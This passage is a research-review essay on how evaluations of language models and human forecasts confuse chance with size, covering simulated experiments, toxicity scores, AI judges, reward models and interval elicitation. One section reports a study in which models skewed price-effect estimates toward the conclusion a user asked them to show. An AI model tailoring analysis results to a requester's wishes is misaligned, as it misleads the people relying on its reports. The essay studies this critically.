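The models' answers were nearly as realistic as the regressions', but their errors about effects were twice as large. Across countries, errors in the realism of answers and errors about effects had a correlation of only 0.10.

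An effect is a difference between groups, so errors that are the same in both groups cancel. If a model's answers are 20 points too high both for people who read a message and for people who didn't, its estimate of the effect is exactly right. If its answers are perfect for one group and 5 points too high for the other, they are much closer to people's real answers, but the estimate of the effect is wrong by 5 points.

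Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the predicted effects worse. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the real answers of six similar people, and it increased the error in the predicted effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of the tree task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model reason from each person's values reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic.

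Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. This generally reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimates of how much the messages changed attitudes, but its predictions for the tree task showed no consistent pattern. So the model could partly follow the direction of an argument without accurately predicting how much the argument would change behaviour. All three models were small, so larger ones may do better. Li and Ji recorded the simulated people's answers, but not how confident the models were about the effects.

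### Simulated groups

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues simulated group discussions with GPT-4o, using three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in lives lost instead of lives saved, the second whether more deaths make a military incident seem more deliberate, and the third whether people value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers.

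The simulated and human effects had the same sign in five of the six comparisons between groups. In the sixth, the human effect was not statistically significant. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would match at least five of six signs about 11% of the time. The published results may also have appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

When Zhu and colleagues also took significance into account, the simulated and human results agreed in four of the six comparisons. This kind of agreement can be misleading. In a separate analysis of which individuals respond most strongly, 91 of 108 results agreed, but in all 91 neither the humans nor the simulation showed a significant difference. The simulation reproduced none of the significant human differences.

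The sizes were less accurate, and most of the improvement from correcting them came from the human data. For people deciding alone, the typical error in the simulated effects was 0.224, averaged over the experiments' own scales. It fell to 0.112 when the researchers corrected the simulation with a quarter of the human data, and to 0.038 with three-quarters. But in a direct comparison, a quarter of the human data alone was about as accurate as the best combination of that data with the simulation, with average errors of 0.086 and 0.085.

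Zhu and colleagues also used the simulation to adjust estimates from unrepresentative groups of people. The adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction in 53.9% of cases but brought it closer to the truth in only 40.7%. So in about 13% of cases, the adjustment was in the right direction but so large that the estimate ended up no closer.

The confidence intervals around the simulated effects don't measure GPT-4o's confidence in its predictions, because adding more simulated people would narrow them even if the model were completely wrong about real people.

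### Consistent answers that inflate an effect

If a model's answers vary too little, this can inflate a standardized effect such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the average ratings of two groups differ by 0.2 points, d is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1 point and 20 when it is 0.01 points.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) simulated 14 psychology experiments with GPT-4o and three small open models. They generated 1,000 responses for each set-up at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, where the answers varied least, 12 standardized effects were above 4, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human replication project they used for comparison was above 2.

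This calculation can produce a large effect size when models give nearly the same answer every time, even if the difference they predict is small and they express no confidence in it. Reporting the difference in points on the original scale would avoid this inflation, though the difference could still be wrong. In three cases, changing the temperature also turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

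### Asking for a conclusion changes the estimate

The size of the effect a model reports can also depend on what the user wants to hear. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices before and after a merger, along with tools for running code. They built in eventual price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and none in the other three, averaging 4.17% by the end of the period. Because prices rose gradually, a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find a rise of about 2%.

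The models received the same data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. Most models analysed the data 30 times for each request. Among the models that did best with the neutral request, asking them to show a rise generally increased the estimate, and asking them to show no rise reduced it. Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reduced their estimates especially sharply. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

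Neither loaded request mentioned size, so a user who asked for evidence that prices rose could receive an exaggerated estimate of how much they rose.

But the average estimates don't show what changed, because Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero. An average of 2% could mean that the model found a 2% rise every time, or that it found a 4% rise half the time and no effect the other half. The request would have changed the size of the reported effect in the first case, and how often the model reported an effect in the second. Allen and Peterson recorded the direction, size and statistical significance of each result, so they could distinguish these cases. They didn't record the models' confidence, and statistical significance isn't a substitute for confidence, because it comes from the analysis a model chose to run.

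### Severe words and mild numbers

A model can also describe the size of a single event inconsistently. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025, revised 2026) had two models invent recessions for testing investment portfolios. Each scenario included figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and a written explanation. In the main run, from August 2026, GPT-5.6-luna produced 838 usable scenarios, with growth between 1.5 and 7.5 percentage points below the International Monetary Fund's forecast.

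A separate program scored the severity of each explanation without access to the figures. If the words and numbers matched, severity scores would rise as growth fell, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.12. Average growth differed by only about 0.8 points between the mildest and the most alarming explanations.

The prompts explain much of the size of these recessions. Each prompt specified a contained, severe or systemic crisis and suggested a range for the fall in growth, and GPT-5.6-luna usually stayed near the middle of that range. Among contained crises, words and numbers seemed to match, with a correlation of −0.85 after a correction for how little the figures varied, but the result was weaker in a repeat run. The severe and systemic crises, which made up almost three-quarters of the scenarios, showed no clear relation. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, the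 recessions became 1.6 points milder on average and the overall correlation was practically zero.

The scoring program may be partly responsible for the weak relation, because nobody had checked its scores against experts' judgements. But the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave both the new level of each figure and its change from the forecast, and the two contradicted each other in 90% of its scenarios, an inconsistency that didn't depend on the scoring program.

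The scenarios included no probabilities, so the mismatch is between two descriptions of size, not between confidence and size. It still affects the simulated losses, because the explanation's wording determines half of the index that sets market turbulence, while the expected fall in prices depends only on the figures. A mild recession described in alarming words therefore produces turbulent simulated markets with only a small expected fall.

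## Evaluation scores that treat a probability as a degree

Soleimani used a program to score how alarming each recession scenario sounded. Evaluators use similar automatic scores to measure how toxic a model's output is, how serious its mistakes are and how much better one answer is than another. Several of these scores are probabilities, so an evaluator who reads them as amounts confuses chance with size.

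### What a toxicity score means

Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as insults and threats. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The score is a probability. In an example from the documentation, which a user quoted on the code-sharing site GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would see it as toxic.

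A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a serious but veiled threat. Suppose 95 of 100 readers find "What a stupid question" toxic, but only 40 find "I know which school your daughter goes to" toxic, because the rest take it for small talk. A classifier that predicted these shares perfectly would give the insult 0.95 and the threat 0.40. Anyone who read these scores as amounts would reverse the severity effect, inferring severity from probability, and consider the insult more than twice as toxic as the threat.

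Perspective also has a score for severe toxicity, but this score is the probability that a reader would see a comment as very toxic. It works like an exceedance probability for a higher threshold, and it doesn't show how far above that threshold a comment is.

The scores may not match the share of offended readers either. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a much higher share than in most real discussions. In that balanced set, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the lower share divides those odds by 19, which leaves a probability of about 17%.

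### Averages and maximums

Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to study online discussion. Many such papers average the scores, which is a reasonable way to measure frequency. If the scores are calibrated, an average of 0.1 means that a random reader would find a random comment toxic 10% of the time. The same average could come from 100 comments that are each toxic to one reader in ten, or from 10 that are toxic to everyone and 90 that are toxic to no one. The average doesn't show how bad the toxic comments are.

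Some researchers define the score as a probability and then use it as an amount. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means 7 in 10 people would find the text toxic, then derives a "toxicity value" for each user from their combined text. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) also calls the score a probability, but equates a higher score with a more toxic text. Its author joined the replies each user had received and scored them together. A longer text has more chances to offend a reader, so a user with many mildly rude replies could score higher than a user with one vicious reply. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. If that limit applied to the joined replies, most replies to popular users had no effect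 on the score.

Other researchers average the scores for several attributes. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) averages the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults "to show total toxicity". *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averages five attributes to get a tweet's overall toxicity. Averaging tends to give higher scores to comments that are offensive in several ways than to comments that are seriously offensive in one.

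Protecto's *Toxicity Score Examples*, published by a software company to help customers set up its toxicity filter, includes two comments that illustrate the problem:

| Score | "You're really dumb, aren't you?" | "If you make this mistake again, I will kill you" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Insult | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Obscene | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Threat | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Identity attack | 0.00 | 0.00 |
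| Average of the five | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The insult beats the death threat both on toxicity alone and on the average (calculated here from Protecto's figures). The threat isn't even veiled.

Language-model evaluators often use the maximum instead. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had models continue about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, 25 times each. They argued that Perspective's calibration allowed them to interpret its score as a probability of toxicity. They then took the highest of the 25 scores for each opening and used its average to measure how toxic a model's worst output was. A second measure, the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more, was meant to capture how often the model produced toxic text. These are the results for openings that were not themselves toxic:

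| Model | Average highest score | Openings with a score of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 50% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.49 | 44% |

The two columns rank the models identically, which isn't surprising, since one averages the highest scores and the other counts how many of those same scores reach 0.5. Neither measures severity. If a model's 25 continuations included both the stupid-question insult and the veiled threat, taking the maximum would treat the insult as the worst output.

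### Veiled hostility in real texts

Perspective's scores do contain some information about how toxic a comment is. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared them with readers' ratings on a graded scale and found that perceived toxicity rose steadily with the score. But even in the highest range of scores, only about half of the comments had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic.

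The relation is weaker when hostility is indirect. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, scored about 3,600 German posts that researchers had checked for antisemitism. Explicitly antisemitic posts had median scores between 0.56 and 0.83, depending on the attribute. Posts that used codes, such as blaming a "financial elite" instead of Jews, had medians between 0.29 and 0.53. On every attribute except threats, posts that criticized antisemitism scored higher than posts that expressed it. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a similar gap. Scores for explicitly misogynistic tweets peaked above 0.7, while scores for implicit misogyny were spread almost evenly, with more very low values than very high ones.

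A low score for a coded message can be a correct probability. In Jigsaw's published training data, 54 crowdworkers gave a text with antisemitic codes an average rating of only 0.33. If most readers miss the code, a classifier that predicts readers' reactions should give the text a low score, however hateful it is.

Perspective also misses hostility that readers notice. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had pairs of students rate 219 excerpts from three news programmes on a scale from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). A sarcastic MSNBC segment about the president received 7.5 from the students and 0.12 from Perspective. On average, the students rated Fox News the least civil, followed by MSNBC and then PBS. Perspective's average score was higher for PBS than for MSNBC, so an evaluator who treated the averages as amounts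 of incivility would have wrongly concluded that PBS was the less civil of the two.

### Perspective's closure and Detoxify

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them. According to their review, the most popular open alternative is Detoxify, whose developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. In the GitHub exchange, the person quoting Perspective's documentation asked whether Detoxify's scores were also probabilities or represented "the extent of the toxicity", and was told that they were probabilities.

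Treating Detoxify's scores as amounts causes particular trouble at the top of the scale. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, a paper from June, used it to score 30,000 continuations from each of four open models. Three very different texts from one model, Mistral-Nemo, scored almost the same:

| Text | Detoxify score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted argument between passengers and a driver | 0.9978 | 6.1 |
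| Fictional threat of violence | 0.9956 | 5.4 |
| Sports fan's rant about losing | 0.9951 | 5.3 |

This pile-up near 1 makes the scores unsuitable for studying extremes. Zhou estimated the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. A positive index means the tail is heavy, so very extreme values remain fairly common. Zero means they become rarer exponentially, and a negative index means there is an upper limit. For the top 5% of scores, the four models had indexes from 0.9 to 1.2, which would imply very heavy tails, even though no score can exceed 1. For the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, the index was −1.01. The ceiling at 1 produced that value, so it can't be used to infer how the model's worst outputs were distributed.

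To remove the upper limit on the scores, Zhou converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). The tail indexes for the top 1% were then between −0.18 and 0, and the models showed no reliable difference in tail shape.

This solves the statistical problem, but log-odds still measure confidence. In the last column of the table, the quoted argument scores higher than the threat of violence because Detoxify gave it about twice the odds of being toxic. Zhou calls the scores severities both before and after the conversion, but neither version shows which text is worse.

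### AI judges that average severity levels

Evaluators increasingly ask a language model to rate outputs on a scale. The model computes a probability for each possible rating, so an evaluator can average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one.

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, use this method for software that reads text from images. The standard error rate treats every wrong character alike, although "strategicallv" is easy to correct and a wrong letter in an agency's name is not. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rates each error from 0 (cosmetic) to 4 (the text reads perfectly but is false, so nothing alerts the reader). With p₀ to p₄ as the probabilities of the five levels, the severity is

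severity = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄) ÷ 4

An average level of 2 can mean that the judge is certain of a 2 or that it is evenly split between 0 and 4. The last row of this table assumes that errors at the five levels cost $0, $1, $3, $10 and $50:

| | Certain of level 2 | Even split between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of level 4 | 0% | 50% |
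| Expected cost | $3 | $25 |

The average is an expected severity, like the mean of 9 mm on a day that will probably stay dry. It is suitable for adding up harm over many errors only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated and each step on the scale represents the same amount of harm. Nguyen and Zang acknowledge that they assume equal steps. The chance of level 4 may matter more to someone deciding whether to check a particular error by hand.

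Using only the most likely level is also a problem because it ignores the probabilities of the other levels. A judge that gives a 51% probability to level 0, a cosmetic error, and 49% to level 4 would report a cosmetic error.

Nguyen and Zang checked the averages against readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese. In a test of about 85 single errors per language, the Vietnamese and Chinese readers' ratings agreed better with the averages than with the most likely level. When readers chose between two transcriptions of the same line, they agreed more often with the averages than with a version that sorted errors into three classes by their most likely level. The probabilities therefore contain useful information that is lost when only the most likely level is kept. But for scoring whole transcriptions, a simple error count that ignored case, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings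 at least as well as the averages did.

This comparison can't show that the averages measure degree alone, because the readers' ratings were averages too. If half the readers rate an error harmless and half rate it disastrous, the average is the same as if they had all rated it moderate.

### Scales with described levels

Describing each level of a scale at least makes clear what its numbers are supposed to mean. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) also separates whether a problem is present from how serious it is. Three AI judges read answers to 200 patients' questions and looked for six kinds of risky language, such as instructions about treatment or doses. For each kind, a judge reported whether it was present and rated from 0 to 5 how severe the consequences could be if the patient acted on it. Examples include "Stop your insulin" for level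 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse for level 1.

The severity rating is conditional, like the intensity levels in a tornado outlook. A judge can therefore report that an instruction is clearly present but fairly harmless, which a toxicity score can't show.

Doshi uses the highest severity among the six kinds as an answer's overall risk. The levels only rank severity, so adding them would be meaningless, since two 2s aren't necessarily as bad as one 4. But Doshi also averages the three judges' ratings, which brings back the ambiguity because ratings of 0, 0 and 5 have the same average (1.7) as ratings of 1, 2 and 2.

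Descriptions don't guarantee that judges agree. Doshi measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for treatment instructions, doses, warnings about combining drugs and advice on urgency. It was 0.19 and 0.31 for high-risk medicines and overconfident claims, which require more clinical judgement.

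The low figure for overconfident claims affects one of Doshi's main findings. Two models further trained on medical texts averaged about 0.2 and 0.26 points higher than general models on the 0–5 severity scale for overconfident claims. That difference could come from more frequent claims or more serious ones, so it needs to be read alongside the separate figures for how often the claims appeared.

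### What a preference reveals about quality

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a quality score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between choices and quality is the Bradley–Terry model:

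chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Rearranging it gives the difference in quality that a given share of choices implies:

r_A − r_B = ln(chance ÷ (1 − chance))

Suppose A corrects an obvious spelling mistake in B, and 95% of raters prefer A. The implied difference is ln 19, or 2.94. Now suppose C corrects a dangerous dose in D, but few raters know enough medicine to notice, so only 60% prefer C. The implied difference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The formula makes the spelling correction look about seven times as valuable as the medical one.

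*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example in which raters almost always prefer each of two corrections, so the formula treats the corrections as equally important.

The defence of Bradley–Terry is that raters hesitate more when two answers are close in quality, so the share of choices should reveal how far apart they are. This is correct if the random variation in raters' judgements, or noise, is the same for every pair. It is the same condition that lets a basketball fan convert a chance of winning into a margin. If the noise varies, the formula becomes

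true difference = noise scale × ln(chance ÷ (1 − chance))

A spelling correction worth 10 cents would win 95% of choices if the noise scale were 3.4 cents. A medical correction worth $5 would win 60% if the noise scale were about $12. Bradley–Terry uses one noise scale for both, so the whole difference in win rates counts as a difference in quality.

Developers usually can't observe the share of choices that favor one answer over another, because most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers. The reward model has to estimate that share from choices between other answers.

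### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from data that records only which answer is better on each prompt. For example, one model might be better at medical questions and another at style. One developer cares more about medicine and another about style, but both agree on which answer to each question is better. The developers would provide identical data, so any method would select the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong one. The proof treats each preference as fixed, so it doesn't rule out learning how strong a preference is from how often people choose an answer, though that still depends on the assumption about noise.

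To measure strength of preference directly, the researchers asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another. The participants gave more than 25,000 judgements, each taking roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice.

In one experiment, the two models differed on only three prompts, so participants could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. A single choice on each prompt therefore leaves out information that matters to people. The experiment didn't test whether repeated choices would have supplied it.

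The benefit was larger in a simulated experiment. Whitfill and Slocum took an existing reward model's scores as the true quality of each answer, then trained a language model either on the exact differences in score between answers or only on which answer scored higher. The average gain in quality over the starting model was 50% larger when training used the exact differences. People can't report differences that precisely, so this result is closer to a best case.

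The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a chatbot on the real judgements:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer selected | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

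Training on amounts shifted the chatbot's priorities from style towards substance, as intended. But the two versions were about evenly matched overall, and both lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time. The win rates don't show by how much they lost.

The amounts cluster more tightly around the middle and have fewer extreme values than they would under Bradley–Terry's logistic curve. Whitfill and Slocum present this as evidence against the model, but it is weak evidence, because the curve describes the noise in judgements of one pair, while the amounts come from thousands of pairs, whose true differences in quality can follow any distribution.

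### Agreement as a sign of strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, provide some support for the defence. Their method ranks comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference is, then trains a reward model to predict larger differences in quality for comparisons higher in the ranking. They tried three signs on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers:

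| Sign of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points better |
| Rater's own description, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| How quickly the rater answered | Poor |

Agreement also let the reward model match Bradley–Terry's result with about 30% fewer comparisons. Response time may have failed because raters had to answer several other questions about each pair, which affected how long they took.

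An improvement this large on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that agreement is related to strength, because the benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers the right answer, not whether it predicts the right difference in quality. Agreement could improve that result by identifying the most reliable choices. For example, all four raters may prefer the same answer because the other has a spelling mistake, so their preference is reliable even though the mistake is unimportant.

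Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of how well a reward model predicts the size of a difference in quality. It is the correlation between the predicted and true differences, ignoring which answer is better, so a model can't score well just by getting the direction right. In simulations, where the true differences were known, their method did better than Bradley–Terry on this measure. Real preference data doesn't include the true differences, so the result for agreement on MultiPref can't show whether the noise is the same for every pair. For each pair, MultiPref does include four choices and the raters' descriptions of how strong their preferences were. If the noise were equal, pairs with the same level of agreement should have similar descriptions, whether the answers differ in spelling or in medical advice.

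## Ways of asking that keep chance and size apart

A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one of them is, so Whitfill and Slocum also asked people for an amount. Similarly, someone who asks a language model for a single number, such as the chance of an outcome, has to guess the outcome's size. Asking for both the chance and the size can avoid this.

### One question in six formats

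Suppose a town wants to know how much flood damage it will suffer next year. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a flood. If one happens, the damage has a median of $2 million and a 90% chance of falling between $500,000 and $8 million (the figures below assume a lognormal distribution). The same belief looks different in each format:

| Format | Answer | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
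| One probability | 20% chance of any damage | How much damage a flood would do |
| Point estimate with a confidence | $0, 80% confident | What counts as right, and how much damage a flood would do |
| 90% interval | $0 to $2 million | The chance of a flood, and how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are |
| Quantiles | 50%: $0; 90%: $2 million; 95%: $3.5 million; 99%: $8 million | The exact chance of a flood, which could be anything from 10% to 50% |
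| Bins | No damage: 80%; under $1 million: 4.1%; $1–5 million: 13.1%; over $5 million: 2.8% | How far above $5 million the damage could go |
| Two parts | 20% chance of a flood; if one happens, a median of $2 million and a 90% range of $0.5–8 million | What counts as a flood, unless the question defines it |

A point estimate is ambiguous even without a stated confidence. The forecaster could answer $0, which is the median and the most likely outcome, or $570,000, which is the mean. A 90% interval is ambiguous too. The shortest one runs from $0 to $2 million, but the one between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from $0 to $3.5 million.

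Forecast intervals mix chance with size. If a new flood wall cut the chance of a flood to 10%, the shortest 90% interval for damage would shrink to just $0, even though a flood would do as much damage as before. If the forecast instead gave the chance of a flood and, separately, the damage if one happened, only the chance would change. The Storm Prediction Center's outlooks use this format, giving the chance of a tornado and its likely intensity if one forms.

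Two-part answers, which give the chance that something happens and its likely size if it does, suit quantities that are often zero. A share price has no natural "nothing happens" outcome, but a forecaster could still give the chance of a gain and the likely sizes of a gain and a loss.

### A forecast of 3 with a confidence of 0.65

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents FOReCAst, a benchmark of 2,256 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that pairs each answer with a confidence. In one example, the question is how many spacecraft will land on the moon in 2025, and the listed answer is 3, with a confidence of 0.65.

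An answer of "three landings" with 65% confidence could mean a 65% chance of exactly three landings, a 65% chance of two to four, or that the answer deserves 65% of full marks. The first meaning doesn't work for a continuous quantity such as temperature, because the chance of any exact value is zero. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues quote a similar point about long written answers in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (2025): a confidence of x% can mean an x% chance that the answer is fully correct, or certainty that x% of it is correct. They ask instead for a predicted quality score and a 95% prediction interval around it.

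In FOReCAst, the 0.65 has none of these meanings. It comes from the final Metaculus crowd forecast, and the formula can be rearranged as

confidence ÷ (1 − confidence) = √(crowd's probability density at the true answer ÷ density if every value were equally likely)

A confidence of 0.65 therefore means that the crowd's density at 3 was about 3.4 times what an even spread would give. The chance of three landings would be roughly 17% if the question allowed a range of 20 landings, and about 3% if it allowed 100.

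The benchmark then converts the confidence into a standard deviation:

standard deviation = 20 × (1 − confidence) + 1 × confidence

The formula turns a confidence into a standard deviation without using any information about how much the quantity varies. A confidence of 0.65 gives a standard deviation of 7.65, whatever the unit. A bell curve centred on 3 landings with that standard deviation gives a 35% chance of fewer than zero landings. For a cost, the same confidence would give a standard deviation of $7.65 if the forecast were in dollars and $7.65 million if it were in millions of dollars.

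Yes-or-no questions have a related problem. The benchmark converts a crowd forecast of 100% for the correct answer into a confidence of 0.73, and a forecast of 90% into 0.70. A model that matched the crowd's 90% would get a penalty of 0.04, while a model that reported 70% would get none.

The results reveal little about current systems. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tested small, old models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2-7B, and calculated confidence from token probabilities because most of the models couldn't state a sensible percentage.

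### Producing a range and judging one

People's apparent overconfidence depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, which psychologists call format dependence. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported in 1999 that people are far more overconfident when they produce a range than when they judge the chance that a statement such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants" is true. Hansson, Juslin and Winman reported in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003) that ranges meant to be 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values. Haran's doctoral dissertation gives a typical figure of about 50% for 90% ranges.

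The 1999 study compared statements about one side of a threshold with ranges that have two ends, so the questions differed in more than one way. Hansson and colleagues removed that difference. They asked 20 students for ranges that had a 50%, 75% or 100% chance of containing a country's population, and asked another 20 to judge the chance that each of those same ranges contained the true figure. The second group's probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average, which made them significantly less overconfident than the students who had produced the ranges. When the second group produced ranges of their own, they became about as overconfident as the first.

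People can be asked either to produce a range that has a set chance of containing the answer or to judge the chance that a given range contains it. Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how few examples people can recall. Suppose someone estimates Burma's population by thinking of three other Asian countries and uses the smallest and largest populations as the ends of a 100% range. If all four countries are like random draws, Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth by population, so the range has only a 50% chance of containing the answer. A simulation with 188 countries gave about the same result. But if someone else supplies the range, the share of recalled countries that fall inside it is a nearly unbiased estimate of the chance that it contains the answer. This explanation doesn't require people to confuse chance with size.

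In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in two experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged given ranges instead of producing their own. They also devised a procedure for finding a range with a set probability. A program shows a range, and the person estimates the probability that it contains the true value. If the estimate is above the target, the next range is narrower, and if it is below, the next is wider, until the estimate matches the target. The resulting ranges were less overconfident than ones people produced directly, but the improvement did not carry over when people later answered in another format.

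### A probability for every bin

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers to a question into bins and asked people for the probability of each, with a required total of 100%. To get a 90% range, they started with the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins, or part of one, until the total reached 90%. These ranges contained the true answer more often than 90% ranges that people stated directly:

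| Question | Participants | Stated directly | Calculated from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time | 103 | 73.8% | 88.4% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month's time | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

The near-perfect result for Pittsburgh is less impressive than it looks because the actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment was close to asking 103 people the same question. The study of presidents is a better test because it covers 16 elections spread over a century. People who used the bins in that study were still overconfident.

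Most of the improvement came from wider ranges, not better estimates. For the presidents, the average width rose from 18 to 36 years, while the midpoints were no closer to the truth. Haran and colleagues didn't use a score that penalizes width, so their results don't show how much better the forecasts were overall. But width can't explain all of the improvement. In Pittsburgh, people also gave 5% and 95% quantiles. These were 33°F apart on average, slightly wider than the 32°F ranges from bins, but they contained the answer only 73.8% of the time. The quantile ranges varied much more in width from person to person, with some very wide and others still narrow.

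The choice of bins also affects the answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw more, narrower bins gave more of them a probability above zero, but their ranges were still narrower than those of people who saw fewer, wider bins. An evaluator who compares forecasters should therefore give them all the same bins.

Using bins had some lasting effect. People who had used bins for eight presidents gave wider ranges when they then stated them directly for other presidents, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for people who hadn't used bins. Haran and colleagues suggest that bins make people consider values they would otherwise overlook.

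People can also build a distribution graphically. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) knew the correct answers because they controlled the information each person saw. Averages, quantiles and ranges calculated from the distribution a person built were more accurate than the person's direct estimates of those numbers. *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, by Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner, compared seven graphical tools with the traditional method. The most complicated tools took people less time and gave more accurate results.

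A good tool can't correct a mistaken belief. In the boulder experiment, people who had seen confidence intervals still showed too little variation between slides when they used a graphical tool. Urminsky (2014), in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, found systematic errors in people's beliefs about outcomes such as the number of heads in ten coin flips, regardless of how they answered.

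### Stated ranges, token probabilities and later correction

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow, and researchers have tried to fix this by asking in other formats and by correcting the ranges afterwards. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval from questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Every answer is a power of ten, and a model states a range by giving the lowest and highest exponents.

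Ranges that should have contained 99% of the answers contained about 65% on average. Coverage hardly changed when the researchers asked for a higher confidence level. The wording is unlikely to be the reason, because the prompt described the range in terms of where the probability lies, and the questions don't involve surveys, so a model had no sampling error to report instead of its own uncertainty.

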